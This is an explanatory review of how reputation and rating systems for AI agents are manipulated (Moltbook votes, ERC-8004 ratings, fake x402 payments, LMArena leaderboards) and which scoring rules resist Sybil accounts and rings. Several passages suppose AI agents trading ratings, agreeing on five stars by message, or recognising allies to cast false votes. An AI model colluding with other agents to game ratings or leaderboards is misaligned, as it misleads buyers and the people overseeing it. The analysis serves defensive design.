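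It is also unclear how much of the activity came from AI agents. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* describes a security flaw that let anyone impersonate any agent on the site until Moltbook fixed it. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that people staged some of the best-known posts. Feng and colleagues cite Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion*, which used the timing of activity to separate human influence from the agents' own behaviour and found that people had started many of the viral trends.

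Evidence from the time of day is mixed on whether people were directing the agents. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during North American and European working hours, and inferred that people were directing most of the agents. *The Lobster Tank* found that posts were spread almost evenly over 24 hours, but a person's script could also produce that pattern without the agents making their own decisions.

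The best evidence of manipulation on Moltbook is of Sybil accounts, which one operator uses to inflate its own score. The evidence that separate agents traded upvotes is much weaker. The "Karma for Karma" posts show that some accounts wanted to trade, but the studies do not identify any pair of separately owned agents that exchanged upvotes.

Groups that interacted closely are hard to interpret. *The Lobster Tank* identified a community of 376 agents that commented mainly on one another's posts, and credited them with some of the site's best writing. They may have liked similar work, or they may have returned one another's attention out of courtesy. Price and colleagues found 14 accounts that promoted the cryptocurrency Nano and posted in the same few submolts. Those accounts could have had one operator, or several owners who were all enthusiastic about Nano.

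Moltbook's voting records, if they include names and times, could reveal more about vote trading than the public comments can. A researcher could check whether agents became more likely to upvote agent B after B had upvoted them, compared with similar agents that B had not upvoted. But if agents could not see who had voted for them, a pattern of returned votes would point to shared tastes, a common operator or an arrangement made elsewhere. The researcher would also need separate evidence that the agents had different owners.

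## Can ratings in AI agent marketplaces be trusted?

In agent marketplaces built on blockchains, a good rating can bring in paid work, and anyone can see which account gave it. Karma on Moltbook, by contrast, earned agents no money, and researchers could not see who had cast each vote.

A blockchain is a shared record that anyone can read and, for a small fee, add to. An account on it is called a wallet. One person can create any number of wallets for free without giving a name, but a new wallet is empty, so someone usually has to send it money before it can be used to pay a fee.

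### How the registry and the payments work

ERC-8004, the standard for listing and rating agents, went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and on two other large blockchains a few days later. It relies on smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain. One contract lets an owner register an agent and link to a file describing its services. Another accepts ratings, each with a number, up to two labels such as "quality" or "uptime", and an optional link to evidence such as proof of payment.

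The contract lets anyone rate an agent except its owner and anyone the owner has authorised to manage it. An owner can get around this by using another wallet.

The first draft of the standard, *ERC-8004* (2025) by De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, required every rater to be a registered agent. The agent doing a job also had to authorise the client's rating when it accepted the work. These rules would have kept out strangers, but agents trading ratings would have authorised each other. Their trades would have been easier to find, though, because each rating would have named two registered agents. Under the current rules, a rating can come from a wallet with no known connection to any agent.

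The rating contract does not check whether a rater has paid the agent. Many agents take payment through x402, a payment protocol. A buyer's software requests something, such as a market price, and the seller's server replies with a bill. The buyer signs an authorisation to pay, usually in USDC, a digital token worth one dollar. A company acting as a facilitator then submits the payment to the blockchain and pays the fee.

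### Does the average rating mean anything?

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Wallets that gave ratings | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
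| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |

Most of the registered agents were placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file that listed a service. The registry has grown since then. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 386,665 agents and 527,270 ratings across 26 blockchains in August, with 79% of the ratings on Base. However, it reports fewer agents on Ethereum and Base, and fewer ratings on BNB Smart Chain, than Xiong and colleagues found in May, so the two teams probably counted differently.

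Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for relying on an average rating, and the registry failed all of them. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale. A few dishonest raters must not be able to move the average at will. Each rating must reflect a real transaction, and manipulating the average must cost more than it earns.

The ratings use many scales. On Ethereum, some raters used the label "review" for scores out of 5 and others for scores out of 100. On Base, 730 entries recorded an agent's revenue. If an agent has one rating of 4 out of 5 and one revenue entry of $1,600, its average "rating" is 802.

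The average is also easy to move. Suppose an agent has n ratings that average m, and its operator wants to raise the average to a target t by adding k ratings at the maximum value, V. The new average is

(nm + kV)/(n + k).

Setting this equal to t and solving for k gives

k = n(t − m)/(V − t).

If ten ratings average 80 out of a maximum of 100, the operator needs 10 × 10/10 = 10 more top ratings to raise the average to 90. Reaching 95 instead would take 10 × 15/5 = 30, because each top rating adds less as the average approaches the maximum.

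The operator in this example needs only one rating, because the contract does not limit scores to 100. A single score of 190 could raise the average from 80 to 90, since (10 × 80 + 190)/11 = 90. An operator could also use one extreme score to lower a competitor's average. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one score of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero.

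There was also almost no evidence that the ratings followed real jobs. Depending on the blockchain, 98.7% to 100% of them came with neither a proof of payment nor a reference to a task. Raters might have left these out, so Xiong and colleagues checked the payment history of every rater on Base. Of these raters, 93.8% had never made the kind of payment x402 uses, and their wallets had given 94.9% of the ratings. Some may have paid another way, paid from another wallet, or used a free service.

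Finally, manipulation costs very little. The median fee for one rating was $0.0027 on Base, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.055 on Ethereum. Even if the contract limited scores to 100, the ten ratings in the example would cost about 3 cents on Base. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median agent had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a rating. Manipulation is therefore cheap relative to what an agent earns, but most of these agents had little income for a better rating to increase.

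The designers of ERC-8004 did not intend a plain average to serve as a trust score. The contract requires anyone requesting an average to specify which raters to include, and the standard warns that including everyone invites Sybil accounts. It leaves outside services to vet the raters, but Xiong and colleagues found that the rater reputation system it envisages did not yet exist. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for controlling payments between agents, cites their results as a reason not to rely directly on the registry's ratings.

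### Who gave the ratings?

To look for Sybil accounts, Xiong and colleagues traced where each rater's wallet got its first money. If wallet A sent B and C their first money, and B sent D its first money, then B, C and D belong to the same group. They also combined groups across blockchains when the same wallet had funded them. They flagged raters who shared a funder in this way, then recalculated every agent's average rating with those raters excluded.

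| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters flagged | 74% | 59% | 91% |
| Ratings from flagged raters | 41% | 96% | 93% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings | 16% | 78% | 87% |
| Rated agents with some flagged and some other ratings | 164 | 154 | 2,677 |
| Median change in these agents' scores after removal | −11.0 | +9.1 | +0.2 |

Removing the flagged raters' ratings left most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base with no ratings. Most rated agents on Ethereum were unaffected, because the flagged raters had rated only about a quarter of them.

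Removing the flagged raters' ratings lowered average scores on Ethereum, as expected if those raters were all trying to inflate them. The drop was especially clear among agents that listed a service, whose scores fell by a median of 15.9 points. On BNB Smart Chain, scores rose, so the flagged raters had been less generous than the others. On Base, the median hardly changed. Another version of the paper, covering the same number of rated agents, reports a rise of 9.0 points on Base and a fall of only 7.0 on Ethereum, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

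One funder was behind 20 flagged wallets that gave 21,863 ratings, about 74% of all the ratings on BNB Smart Chain. Nearly three-quarters of their scores were exactly 70. The wallets rated 312 agents, and each wallet rated the same agent about eight times on average. In their busiest 24 hours, they submitted 6,295 ratings. This pattern suggests a mechanical process more than an effort to lower competitors' scores, though that may have been the aim. I can't easily see how repeated scores of 70 would help an agent stand out, and the researchers do not establish what the operator wanted.

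A group on Ethereum looks much more like ordinary rating inflation. Nine wallets with the same funder gave 90 ratings to three agents. Every wallet rated all three, usually more than once, and 89% of the scores were 100. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of them never made another transaction.

### Could the shared-funder test flag honest raters?

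Wallets with the same funder can be operated by different people. Suppose 500 people buy cryptocurrency on the same exchange, and the exchange sends it to their new wallets from one of its own. If each of them later rates an agent, the test would place all 500 in one group. Tracing the money back through several wallets makes this error more likely, because the test would also group two people who got their first money from different friends if both friends had used the same exchange.

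Xiong and colleagues exclude smart contracts as funders, since these often serve many unrelated users. But exchanges commonly pay out from ordinary wallets, which the test includes. The researchers do not describe removing exchange wallets, and their appendices do not address the problem. In describing their method, they call a group with a common funder a "candidate coordinated campaign", which fits the evidence better than their claim in the abstract that the flagged raters "exhibit coordinated Sybil behavior".

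Companies that set up agents for customers could cause the same error. Xiong and colleagues found that an account associated with one platform, Nookplot, had registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different wallets. If such a company also sent each customer's wallet its first funds, the customers would look like Sybil accounts.

The appendices contain evidence for checking the test. On Base, 770 ratings included a proof of payment, and the researchers flagged 713 of them. They treat these proofs as unverified claims, because a rater can enter anything. But 669 of the proofs contained a code that led to an actual x402 payment, and all but one of those payments went into the escrow account of a marketplace called the Agent Commerce Protocol. At least 612 of the flagged ratings therefore cited a payment that took place. The raters may have been real customers whose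 wallets happened to share a funder, or an operator may have hired its own agents to make the ratings look genuine.

The risk of error differs between blockchains. On BNB Smart Chain, the group of 20 wallets gave most of the ratings, and its behaviour would be suspicious even without a common funder. On Base, the group of 80 wallets gave fewer than 1% of the ratings. These wallets do not help to confirm the 91% figure, because a smart contract funded them and the shared-funder test would not have linked them. Xiong and colleagues report that the largest flagged groups also reused the same scores and labels, which is better evidence that each group had one operator. The smaller groups could include many unrelated people.

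Even when one operator controls a group of raters, it may not be promoting its own agents. The test links raters to one another, but not to the owners of the agents they rate. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no description file, and flagged raters had rated 98.5% of these. Customers could hardly hire such an agent, so its owner would gain little from a high score. Many labels on Base concern risk, such as "contractrisk" and "counterparty", and some ratings may come from automated services that score every agent they find. A service that did this from several wallets would be flagged even if its scores were honest.

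### Would proof of payment help?

Xiong and colleagues recommend that each rating refer to a verified transaction, such as an x402 payment. This would make manipulation harder only if payments are harder to fake than ratings.

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, with a total value of $44.1 million. They divided the payments into three groups:

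| | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet paid itself, or the money never left a closed group | 21% | 54% |
| Internal: payer and recipient belonged to the same linked group | 64% | 17% |
| Unattributed: the money went outside any group they could identify | 15% | 29% |

Most of the fictitious payments came from three wallets, which paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025. The largest internal group sent 31.6 million payments from 337 wallets to a single recipient, which returned 98% of the money to the wallet that had funded the group.

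This activity cost the operators almost nothing, because they got their money back and the facilitators paid the fees. Ling and colleagues estimate the fees for all 136.7 million payments at about $356,000, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. They say the operators had a motive, because public indexes rank services by the number of completed payments and promoters of some digital tokens cite high payment volumes. Payments fell sharply when the largest facilitator began charging on 1 January 2026. Some of the biggest groups were shutting down around the same time, so the charge may not explain the whole fall.

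Ling and colleagues were more careful about shared funders. They did not count exchanges and other widely used services as links between wallets, and they counted any other funder as a link only if nearly all the wallets it funded served the same operation. They also looked for other signs of coordination, such as money returning to the funder or most of a group's wallets making their first payment on the same day. When they set aside every internal group identified only by a common funder, the combined share of fictitious and internal payments fell from 85% to 72%.

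The researchers do not describe the internal payments as fake. A company that manages wallets for its customers might fund them all and also receive their payments, and the transfers could still reflect real demand. The unattributed payments are not necessarily genuine. Only $187,861 of their value went to services listed in the main x402 catalogue. The rest may have gone to unlisted services, private wallets, or operators that the researchers failed to identify.

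Proof of payment would therefore show that money had moved, but not that the payer was an independent customer. An operator could pay its own agent, give it five stars and recover the money. Two separate operators could do much the same by buying from each other at equal prices, like the translation and data-checking agents.

### What would reveal a trade between separate operators?

The ratings and payments provide strong evidence that single operators run many wallets. There is also some evidence, mainly from Ethereum, that operators use these wallets to inflate agents' scores. Neither study identifies two separate operators that exchanged ratings.

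Ling and colleagues measured how often a link from one wallet to another in the payment network was returned. They found a value of 0.025, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 means that every link is returned. The network has more than 700,000 links among over 500,000 wallets, so links would almost never be returned by chance. The figure therefore implies that only about 2.5% of links were returned, which is still several thousand pairs of wallets that paid each other. Many of these pairs may have a single operator. The figure may also miss some reciprocal trades, because an agent can pay from one wallet and receive money in another, and agents can exchange ratings without paying.

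*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) could be a starting point for finding traded ratings. It covers the first 10,000 agents on the Ethereum registry and lists each agent's owner and the wallet behind each of 980 ratings. A researcher could look for pairs of owners who rated each other's agents. The dataset also marks owners who rated their own agents. But the sample is unusual. All the agents were registered within eight hours, ten wallets hold just over half of them, and one wallet gave 66% of the ratings. Common labels include "liveness-check", so some of the ratings may be automatic checks that an agent is online. Liu warns that concentrated ratings are not proof of wrongdoing.

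An operator that wanted to hide a trade of ratings would not rate from the wallet that owns its agent, so researchers would need to group each operator's wallets, leaving out those that belong to exchanges, and then look for ratings traded between groups. To show that two groups had different operators, they would need evidence such as identity checks by an exchange or marketplace. Different funding sources would not be enough, since one person can withdraw money from two exchanges.

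The blockchain also records the time of each rating, so researchers could look for ratings given in return for earlier ones, as suggested for Moltbook's votes. They would still need an independent assessment of the work, because both agents may have deserved their ratings. ERC-8004 includes a third registry for such assessments, but Xiong and colleagues found it was not yet operating on the blockchains they studied.

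Proving that the operators or their agents had agreed to a trade would require the messages between them, which the registry does not store.

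## Which rating rules resist fake accounts and rings?

A marketplace on an open blockchain usually cannot tell which wallets share an operator, but it can choose how to turn ratings into scores. Some rules give fake accounts much less influence than a plain average does. The marketplace can also restrict who rates whom and when, which matters more for rings of separate agents.

### Why counting accounts fails

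Douceur (2002) showed in *The Sybil Attack* that without a central authority to certify identities, one participant can always pass as several, except under unrealistic assumptions about everyone's resources and coordination. Beznosov's lecture slides, *Sybils* (2012), list the four results behind this conclusion.

If a marketplace makes each new account solve a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer an hour, an operator with 50 times as much computing power can open 50 accounts in that hour. The puzzle limits fake accounts only if every account has to solve it at the same time. Otherwise, even an ordinary computer can open any number of accounts by solving one puzzle after another.

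Vouching for newcomers has a similar weakness. If the marketplace admits any account that three existing accounts vouch for, three cooperating accounts can admit as many others as they like. This is true whether one operator controls all three accounts or three operators collude.

A marketplace could check identity documents instead. But Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anduin* that a credential shows who someone is, not how good their service is, and that identity standards for people do not suit software agents well. For example, one person may have good reasons to run twenty agents.

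### Can a rule treat every account alike?

A rating rule is symmetric if scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, not on which accounts gave them. Traupman describes such reputations as "invariant under relabeling of nodes". A plain average and a count of endorsements are both symmetric.

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric rule is Sybil-proof. Take Sybil-proof to mean that an agent can never draw level with a higher-ranked one just by adding accounts it controls. A rule that gives everyone the same score passes this test, but it is useless. Any other symmetric rule fails, as a short argument shows:

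1. The operator of a low-ranked agent opens a fake double of every account on the marketplace, including the top-ranked one.
2. The doubles rate one another exactly as the originals did. No ratings pass between the originals and the doubles.
3. Swapping every account with its double leaves the pattern of ratings unchanged, so a symmetric rule must give each double the same score as its original.
4. The operator now owns an account that ties for first place.

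Giving more weight to ratings from highly rated accounts does not help, because the doubles of those accounts have high ratings too. Xia and Wang (2026) note in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* that the result applies to scores like PageRank, Google's original measure of web pages, in which a link from a well-linked page counts for more.

The argument does not apply to a rule that starts from the buyer's own contacts, because such a rule treats the buyer's account differently from all the others and so is not symmetric. Trust passes from the buyer to the sellers it has paid, from them to their other customers, and so on. No trust reaches the doubles, because neither the buyer nor anyone it trusts has dealt with them. The drawback is that a seller no longer has a single public score, because each buyer sees a different one.

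Some asymmetric rules are Sybil-proof, according to Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*. But asymmetry alone is not enough. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, found that fake accounts could still bring large gains, so they proposed stricter requirements than Cheng and Friedman's. Most practical systems therefore try to limit an attacker's gains rather than promise to eliminate them, which is why Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, call their system "Sybil tolerant".

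### How EigenTrust uses pre-trusted accounts

A marketplace can keep a single public score for each agent if it starts from a few accounts that it already trusts. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003), designed such a rule to help users of file-sharing networks avoid fake files. On a marketplace it would work like this:

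1. Each account divides one unit of trust among the agents it has dealt with. For example, a buyer that got eight good jobs from one agent and two from another gives them 0.8 and 0.2.
2. Each account passes on its current score in those proportions.
3. A fixed share of all trust, a, returns to the pre-trusted accounts, which might be test buyers that the marketplace runs itself.
4. The calculation repeats until the scores stop changing.

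In symbols, where pᵢ is account i's share of the pre-trusted group (0 for accounts outside it),

new score of i = (1 − a) × (sum over all accounts j of j's score × the share of j's trust given to i) + a × pᵢ.

A network of fake accounts that nobody else has rated ends up with a score of zero, because no trust ever enters it.

A pair with some real customers does much better. Suppose X and Y rate only each other, and outsiders' ratings bring X an amount of trust f in each round. If a is 0.2, the scores settle where

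X = f + 0.8Y and Y = 0.8X,

which gives X = 2.78f and Y = 2.22f. Together the pair has 5f, five times what its customers gave it. If X had passed its trust on to outsiders, it would have had only about f. The arithmetic is the same whether Y is a separate agent or X's own second account.

In general, a closed group can multiply the trust it receives by up to 1/a. Raising a to 0.5 would cut the maximum multiple from five to two, but a marketplace's scores would then depend more on the opinions of a few pre-trusted accounts. Whoever chose those accounts would have a lot of power over the ranking.

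Donato, Paniccia and colleagues report that EigenTrust withstood three kinds of coordinated attack but did poorly against another, in which two kinds of malicious account worked together. On a marketplace, for instance, some ring members could earn trust through honest work and pass it to members that did no honest work.

### How a maximum-flow rule limits fake payments

A maximum-flow rule treats each past payment as a link whose capacity is the amount paid. A seller's rating is the most trust that can flow from the buyer to the seller through these links.

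Suppose a buyer has paid provider P 10. A fake account has paid P 1 and has paid its own seller 1,000. Trust can travel from the buyer to P, from P to its other customer (the fake account), and from there to the seller. The narrowest pipe sets the limit:

min(10, 1, 1,000) = 1.

The payment of 1,000 does not raise the seller's rating. Nor does splitting the fake account into a hundred accounts that each pay 0.01 to P, because the total is still 1. To raise the rating to 10, the operator has to pay 10 in real money to P. Paying itself costs an operator little more than the transaction fee, but it loses whatever it pays to an honest provider.

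Ramji and colleagues at Circle, the company behind USDC, built three versions of this rule. They prove that if an attacker pays honest providers m in total, the rating of the attacker's seller cannot exceed m, however many accounts the attacker opens. Trust can reach the seller only through those payments, and each payment can carry no more trust than the amount paid.

The strictest version also caps every rating at the buyer's total spending, which makes it poor at telling sellers apart. If a buyer has spent $4 in all, every seller that the full $4 of trust can reach gets the same rating. In tests, 78% of buyers saw such ties. An amplified version loosens the cap by letting each of the buyer's payments carry more trust, in proportion to the number of customers shared by the seller paid and the seller being rated. Suppose the buyer has paid $4 to seller P, one customer has paid $8 each to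 P and the rated seller, and another has paid $1 to each. The strict rating is 4 and the amplified rating is 8.

### What did Anduin achieve on real payments?

Ramji and colleagues collected 66 million x402 payments on 16 blockchains between March and August 2026. The payments were worth $6.1 million in total, and the median was one cent. They calculated ratings from 90 days of this data, then looked at 813 buyers that paid an established provider for the first time in the following month. A good rule should have put that provider at the top of the buyer's list, which had 381 candidates on average.

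They also calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to move a new seller up all 813 buyers' lists. The usual similarity rule in the table looks at customers who share a provider with the buyer and recommends what the most of them have bought.

| Rule | Buyer's next provider ranked first | Cost of reaching first place | Cost of reaching the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of payments received | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 |
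| Similarity rule | 23.2% | $358 | $100 |
| Strict maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $1,701 |
| Amplified maximum flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 |

Reaching first place under the amplified rule costs 20% of the $41,331 that the 813 buyers had spent, about 23 times as much as under the similarity rule. Reaching the top ten costs about 11 times as much. The amplified rule is no more accurate than the similarity rule. Ramji and colleagues report a slightly higher accuracy of 23.6% for a version that gives large payments less weight, but they calculated the attack costs for the version in the table.

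An attacker can also choose which buyers to target. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and an attacker could reach the top of that buyer's list for $291, or 2.3% of the buyer's spending. The same attack would cost only $1.86 under the similarity rule, but $291 would still be a small price for winning a large customer.

The accuracy figures measure how well a rule predicts a buyer's next purchase, which may not reflect the quality of the service. Many of the buyers may also not have been independent. Ling and colleagues classed 85% of x402 payments on Base as fictitious or internal to a linked group, but Ramji and colleagues removed only payments from a wallet to itself. An operator's wallets may all follow the same script, which would make their next purchases easy to predict.

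This protection puts newcomers at a disadvantage. A buyer with no past payments sees no ratings, and a new seller has no rating for a given buyer until it wins a customer that has also paid one of that buyer's providers. Of 136,646 buyers, only 3,656 paid anyone in the month after the cutoff, so most had little use for a personal rating.

Payments are probably a better basis for trust than social links. Earlier defences relied on social links and assumed that fake accounts could form few of them with honest accounts, but Beznosov cites a case in which people accepted 3,055 of 8,570 connection requests from fake accounts, or 36%.

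### How AgentValve limits losses

A buyer's agent with a large budget could lose a lot of money by trusting a single inflated rating. *AgentValve*, from October 2026, applies the maximum-flow idea to each payment. An agent can pay a seller only if enough trust connects them, and that trust can't support another payment until the buyer has given feedback.

For example, a customer trusts P with 10, and P trusts Q with 10. The customer pays Q 5, and a smart contract reserves 5 on each link. If the customer likes the work, the contract releases the reserved trust and adds a direct link of 5 from the customer to Q. If not, both links lose the reserved 5. The customer then trusts P with only 5, so P has lost standing by vouching for Q.

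At any moment, honest agents can lose at most the total trust they have placed in dishonest ones. In the tests, this amount stayed the same when the researchers added 10,000 fake accounts. Under a rule that added up positive feedback, the amount at risk would have grown 10,000-fold.

A group of trusted accounts supplies the initial trust. A new seller can buy a small amount of trust from them for a non-refundable fee of the same size, so an operator with a hundred new sellers has to pay the fee a hundred times.

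The protection is currently expensive. On Ethereum, approving the simplest kind of payment costs about 4 to 21 cents, while the median x402 payment is one cent. Many payments would also fail. In a trust network that the researchers built from real Ethereum transactions, the system could approve only half of the attempted payments, even under the loosest limits tested. In 44% of cases, there was not enough trust between the two agents, however the payment was routed. In a larger and denser artificial network, almost every payment went through.

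The limit applies to losses at any one moment, not to total losses over time. If a buyer fails to report bad work before the deadline, the contract restores the trust, and the seller can cheat again.

### What if the ring has real customers?

Both systems treat all colluding accounts as a single attacker, whether one operator runs them or many do. A ring of separate agents that has never had an honest customer therefore gains as little as a set of Sybil accounts.

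But agents that trade endorsements may also do real work. Suppose an honest customer has paid P 10, and P agrees to help Q. Five accounts belonging to Q each pay 10 to P and 10 to Q. P then buys 50 worth of services from Q, which returns the money P received, so the pair has spent only transaction fees. Q's rating for that customer rises to 10 under the strict maximum-flow rule, the amount the customer had paid P, and to 50 under the amplified rule. With ten accounts, the amplified rating would rise to 100.

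The Anduin proof does not cover this case. It assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already uses, and that no honest buyer has ever paid the seller the attacker wants to promote. P violates the first assumption, and Q violates the second if it has customers of its own. The strict rule's limit still holds because nobody can forge the honest customer's payments, but the more accurate amplified rule has no such limit.

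AgentValve's limit on losses covers the ring because it counts all the trust that honest agents have placed in any member. The members cannot increase that total by praising one another, but they can share it, so a customer that trusts P may end up paying Q. P risks losing that customer's trust if Q's work is bad, which deters P from sharing it, but not if the work is mediocre and the customer doesn't complain.

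A ring's members may need to do little real work to gain trust. Xia and Wang studied systems that estimate an agent's ability at one skill from its record in related skills. An attacker with a perfect record in an easy skill and none in the target skill could win the target jobs by fabricating one job. A ring could likewise earn its customers' trust on tiny jobs and use it to win larger ones. Xia and Wang's best defence was to ignore related skills when an agent had never done the target skill, though an attacker could get round this with more effort.

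Another approach is to combine several measures, chosen so that inflating one lowers another. A ring can quickly raise its members' endorsement counts, but a larger share of those endorsements will then come from the same few accounts, which lowers the members' scores for variety of endorsers. Prost proposes ranking each agent by its lowest score. An agent that scores 90 for endorsements and 30 for variety would get 30, while averaging would give it 60.

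Prost proves, for a simplified model, that either some mix of tricks raises every measure by more than it costs, or the attacker's gain is limited by how uneven its honest scores were to begin with. Prost has not built the system, but in simulations with artificial data, rings and fake networks lost rank once they grew beyond a small size. The ranking also became a poorer guide to the quality of honest accounts. An excellent specialist with only a few regular customers would score badly for variety.

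X's Community Notes, which attaches corrections to posts, uses a related rule that favours notes that people with differing views rate as helpful. A marketplace could similarly give praise for a seller more weight when it comes from agents that usually disagree. Ring members who always praise the same sellers would then count for less, but so would honest agents with similar tastes.

### Should buyers and sellers rate each other?

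The systems above change how much an endorsement counts. A marketplace can also make it harder to give one in return for another.

eBay originally let the buyer and seller rate each other after every sale. Prost cites research showing that this feedback was overwhelmingly positive and largely reciprocal, and that fear of retaliation biased it. A buyer who complained about a late parcel might receive a complaint in return. In 2008, eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative or neutral feedback for buyers.

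The reform removed the threat of retaliation, but sellers could still reward a good rating with one of their own. It also took away sellers' main way of warning one another about buyers who did not pay or made false complaints.

Airbnb hid each review until both guest and host had submitted theirs or the review period ended. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz studied a large randomised experiment in which some pairs used this system and others saw each review immediately. Hiding the reviews reduced both retaliation and reciprocal praise, and ratings fell as a result. People also wrote more reviews, perhaps because they wanted to see what the other had written. The researchers found no sign that the change helped guests avoid worse listings.

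Hiding ratings until both sides have submitted them would stop an AI agent from seeing a five-star rating and returning it for the same job. This would be less effective against agents that deal with each other repeatedly, because each learns what its partner gave once both ratings appear and can withhold praise next time. As in the repeated donation game, agents can still keep trading high ratings if they value future dealings enough. Agents that can exchange messages can also agree on five stars in advance.

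Anyone can read what is on a blockchain, so hiding a rating there takes an extra step. Each agent could first publish a coded fingerprint of its rating, then reveal the rating once both fingerprints were published. The fingerprint would prevent an agent from changing its rating before revealing it. This would double the number of transactions, and the marketplace would need a rule for agents that never reveal their ratings.

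### Does it help to ban mutual ratings?

A marketplace could go further and stop an agent from rating anyone that has rated it. The translation and data-checking agents could then not trade five-star ratings directly. But two agents that honestly buy from each other would also lose one of their ratings, and an agent could get around the ban by using a second wallet. Three agents could also rate one another in a circle. If the marketplace banned circles of three, agents could form circles of four, and each extension of the ban would block more honest ratings.

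Xing and Brian tested a similar ban in their simulated conference, which barred two reviewers from reviewing each other's papers in the same round. Among pairs who simply bid on each other's papers, the share of bids that led to the intended assignment fell from 31% to 26%. The share stayed at about 25% for rings of three or more, and fell from 67% to 66.5% for the most elaborate strategy.

The ban did little even against pairs because most pairs never broke it. If each bid has a 31% chance of success, both succeed only about 10% of the time. When only one bid succeeds, one partner does a favour now and the other can return it at a later conference. A permanent ban would prevent this, but it would also permanently exclude honest reviewers. The one-round ban barely affected how well honest reviewers' expertise matched the papers they were assigned.

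### Why random assignment works better

Under random assignment, a conference caps the chance that any particular reviewer gets any particular paper. Xing and Brian found that this cut the success rate of the most elaborate strategy from 67% to 31%. Honest reviewers' expertise matched their papers 96.8% as well as before. Earlier work they cite found a larger loss in matching quality, of 5–15%.

Random assignment also stops partners from checking whether they have kept their promises to each other, since a missed assignment may be bad luck or a broken promise. Xing and Brian therefore advise conferences to announce the cap, because this uncertainty undermines trust between partners only if they know about the cap.

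A marketplace could choose evaluators at random, although it cannot assign customers to sellers that way without taking away buyers' choice. If a ring of five belongs to a pool of 100 evaluators, a member's job has about a 4% chance (4 in 99) of going to one of its four allies. But if anyone can join the pool, an operator could fill it with its own accounts. An operator with 900 of 1,000 accounts would make about 90% of the evaluations, so random assignment works only if the marketplace can control who joins.

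Evaluators also cost money. Ramji and colleagues give $1 as an example of a minimum fee, which is 100 times the median x402 payment. If only one job in 1,000 were evaluated, the fee would average a tenth of a cent per job, which is still 10% of the price of a one-cent job.

The marketplace would also have to decide whether to name the evaluators. Withholding their names would prevent ring members from checking whether an ally kept a promise to approve their work, but it would also prevent outside researchers from seeing who approves whom.

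A simpler alternative is to limit endorsements or charge for them. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, takes one reputation point from anyone who votes down an answer. A marketplace could charge for praise in the same way. This would raise c in the condition for trading, δ ≥ c/b, but the charge would also apply to honest customers, and many might stop rating.

### Can rankings from pairwise votes be manipulated?

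Some rankings do not use ratings at all. On LMArena, a site that ranks language models, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site combines the votes using the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength, ξ, and assumes that

chance that A beats B = e^ξ(A) / (e^ξ(A) + e^ξ(B)).

Nobody rates a model directly, so there are no ratings to reciprocate. But a model's rank depends on results against every other model in the ranking, and an attacker can exploit this to promote its favourite without voting for it.

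Suppose A and B are close rivals, and C and D are weaker. The table gives the percentage of votes that A and B win against each opponent. If every pair meets equally often, the model ranks competitors by their average percentage.

| | Against each other | Against C | Against D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 90% | 40% | 58.3% |
| B | 55% | 60% | 70% | 61.7% |

B leads until A's operator enters a copy of C under another name. A wins 90% of its votes against the copy and B wins 60%, so A's average rises to 66.3% and B's falls to 61.3%. A now leads, even though every voter was honest and nobody changed their mind about A or B.

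False votes between B and C can have the same effect, even though they don't involve A. If they reduce B's share against C from 60% to 45%, B's average falls to 56.7%, and A leads again.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested adding copies of competitors and adding false votes, using about 100,000 past LMArena votes covering 55 models. Adding ten copies of a well-chosen competitor raised most models by one to seven places. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to 4th. Adding up to 10,000 false votes, including votes on other models, raised a model by at most 20 places. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 false votes.

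Honest votes on carefully chosen prompts could also raise a model's rank. One model rose from 33rd to 18th when the researchers added votes on prompts in Hungarian, a language in which it did relatively well. Combining chosen prompts with copies of competitors raised one model by 45 places.

The researchers did not manipulate the live site. They found that the number of false votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the ranking. LMArena's main text ranking has more than five million votes, so manipulating it would take many more false votes than the 10,000 in the experiment.

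An attacker who wants to cast false votes has to know which model wrote each answer. Fleisig and colleagues identified models that anyone can download with more than 80% precision by measuring how likely each model was to have written the answer. For models available only through a company's servers, they compared the wording with a sample answer and were right at least 40–50% of the time. AI agents that vote on one another's work might be able to recognise their allies in a similar way.

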